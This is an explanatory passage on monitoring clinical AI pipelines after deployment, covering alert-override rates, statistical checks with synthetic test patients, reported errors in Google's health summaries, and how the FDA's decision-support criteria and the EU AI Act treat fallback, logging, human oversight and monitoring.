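Penda monitored AI Consult mainly through the "left in red" rate, the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. In the first month, the rate was only slightly lower for clinicians who saw the alerts than for those in shadow mode, who did not see them. Without shadow mode, Penda's managers would have had no baseline for this comparison. The alerts were mostly good, so the managers concluded that clinicians were not acting on them. They began coaching clinicians individually and showing them how they compared with their colleagues, and the rate fell substantially.

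A low rate can be misleading, though, because clinicians could lower it by changing the note until the alert disappeared, without changing the treatment. Other signals are also ambiguous.

| Signal | Possible good reason for a fall | Possible bad reason for a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides of the pipeline's advice | Better drafts | Reviewers have stopped checking |
| Deferrals to a clinician | More complete records | The model guesses more often |
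| Empty searches | A better index | The engine returns passages about the wrong drug |
| Reports of harm | Fewer injuries | Staff no longer link injuries to the tool |

Simple statistics can detect a sudden change. Suppose a system runs 500 searches a day and 4% of them, or 20, normally return nothing. If the searches are independent, the standard deviation is √(500 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 4.4, so a day with more than 33 empty searches would be very unusual. If part of the index went offline and the rate rose to 10%, there would be about 50 empty searches, and staff would know the same day.

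An old apixaban label would not trigger that alarm, because the search would still return a passage. To detect silent faults, a hospital can send synthetic patients with known answers through the live pipeline every day. One could be an 82-year-old with an old creatinine of 1.2 and a new one of 1.7. If the pipeline recommends 5 mg twice daily, staff know something has changed, even though no clinician has complained. The hospital must keep these cases separate from real orders.

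How safe a system appears can also depend on which safety measure is reported. Google tested a chatbot that took medical histories from 98 real patients at one hospital while physicians watched. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* lists the number of interruptions among the safety measures. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), the physicians never had to stop a chat on preset safety grounds, but they corrected or added to as many as six. Reporting only interruptions would have left out up to six chats that needed a physician's help. Zero interruptions among 98 patients is also compatible with a true interruption rate of about 3%.

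### Why so few incidents can be traced

Published incident reports rarely identify which step failed. In January 2026, *The Guardian* reported that health experts had found dangerous errors in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. Search Engine Journal described one summary that advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. A specialist at a cancer charity called the advice completely incorrect and said following it could leave patients too weak for treatment. Google replied that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots and that most of its summaries were accurate.

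Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* (2026) reports that Google later removed the summaries for two searches about normal liver test results. Public information doesn't show whether the search returned poor pages or the model misread good ones. Repeating a search could produce a different summary from different sources, so outsiders could not reliably reproduce the error. Google would need a log of the pages retrieved for the original search to find the cause.

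Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that public health institutions cannot see most of the harm caused by AI health advice. When advice injures someone, no record exists outside the platform, and users have no channel for reporting the injury. The small number of published incidents is therefore weak evidence that few occur. Hospitals are better placed because they have the patient's record and an incident reporting system, but a report that contains only "overdose of apixaban" will not lead anyone to the old creatinine value.

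### The FDA's test for decision support software

In the United States, the legal requirements for a pipeline depend largely on whether it counts as a medical device. A 2016 law excludes some decision support software from that definition, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. The FDA issued the current version on January 29, 2026, replacing one from January 6.

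Decision support software is exempt from device regulation if it meets four criteria, and the FDA regulates the rest as devices, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The software must not analyze medical images or signals. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), it must also display or analyze medical information, support recommendations to a health professional, and let that person "independently review the basis" for the recommendations rather than rely primarily on the software. CITI Program says that software that advises patients or caregivers generally counts as a device.

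The FDA recommends that developers meet the review criterion by disclosing the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs and how they built and validated the algorithm, according to Frier Levitt. Clinicians should also receive relevant information about the patient, including what is known and unknown, National Law Review reports. For apixaban, this suggests that the screen should show the creatinine value with its date, or state that no recent result exists. The FDA also considers how urgent the decision is and how much the software automates, according to another National Law Review article. An agent that drafts a routine prescription for a doctor to check is therefore more likely to pass than one that directs emergency treatment.

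The criterion concerns what the software enables a clinician to do, and does not require developers to measure how often clinicians catch errors. Automation bias can lead clinicians to accept wrong advice even when they can check its basis.

None of the four criteria mentions a fallback, a log or monitoring after release. A developer whose software qualifies for the exemption can leave all three to the hospital. If the software is a device, the manufacturer has further duties, including reporting deaths and serious injuries to the FDA.

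### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets more explicit duties for high-risk systems. Such systems include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the device needs assessment by an outside body. Software that informs treatment decisions usually needs this assessment.

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, developers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically. Hospitals that use the system must monitor its operation, assign oversight to trained people and keep any logs they control for at least six months. Article 72 requires the developer to collect and analyze data on the system's performance throughout its life.

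| Duty | US software that meets the four criteria | High-risk AI in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback | None in the criteria | Robustness, for which backup or fail-safe plans are one option |
| Logging | None in the criteria | Automatic event logs |
| Human review | Clinicians can review the basis for the advice | Overseers can interpret, override and stop the system |
| Monitoring | None in the criteria | Duties for both developers and hospitals |

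Most of these duties do not yet apply to medical devices. Under the original text, they apply from August 2, 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as August 2028. Emergency triage systems are in a separate category. Their original date was August 2, 2026, and the Commission proposed delaying it to December 2027 at the latest. Existing EU device rules already require manufacturers to monitor their products and report serious incidents.

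The Act leaves the technical details open. It sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, and it does not specify what a pipeline should do when a search returns nothing. It also does not list retrieved passages or the dates of laboratory results among the events to log, although developers would need both to find out why the 82-year-old's draft recommended 5 mg.
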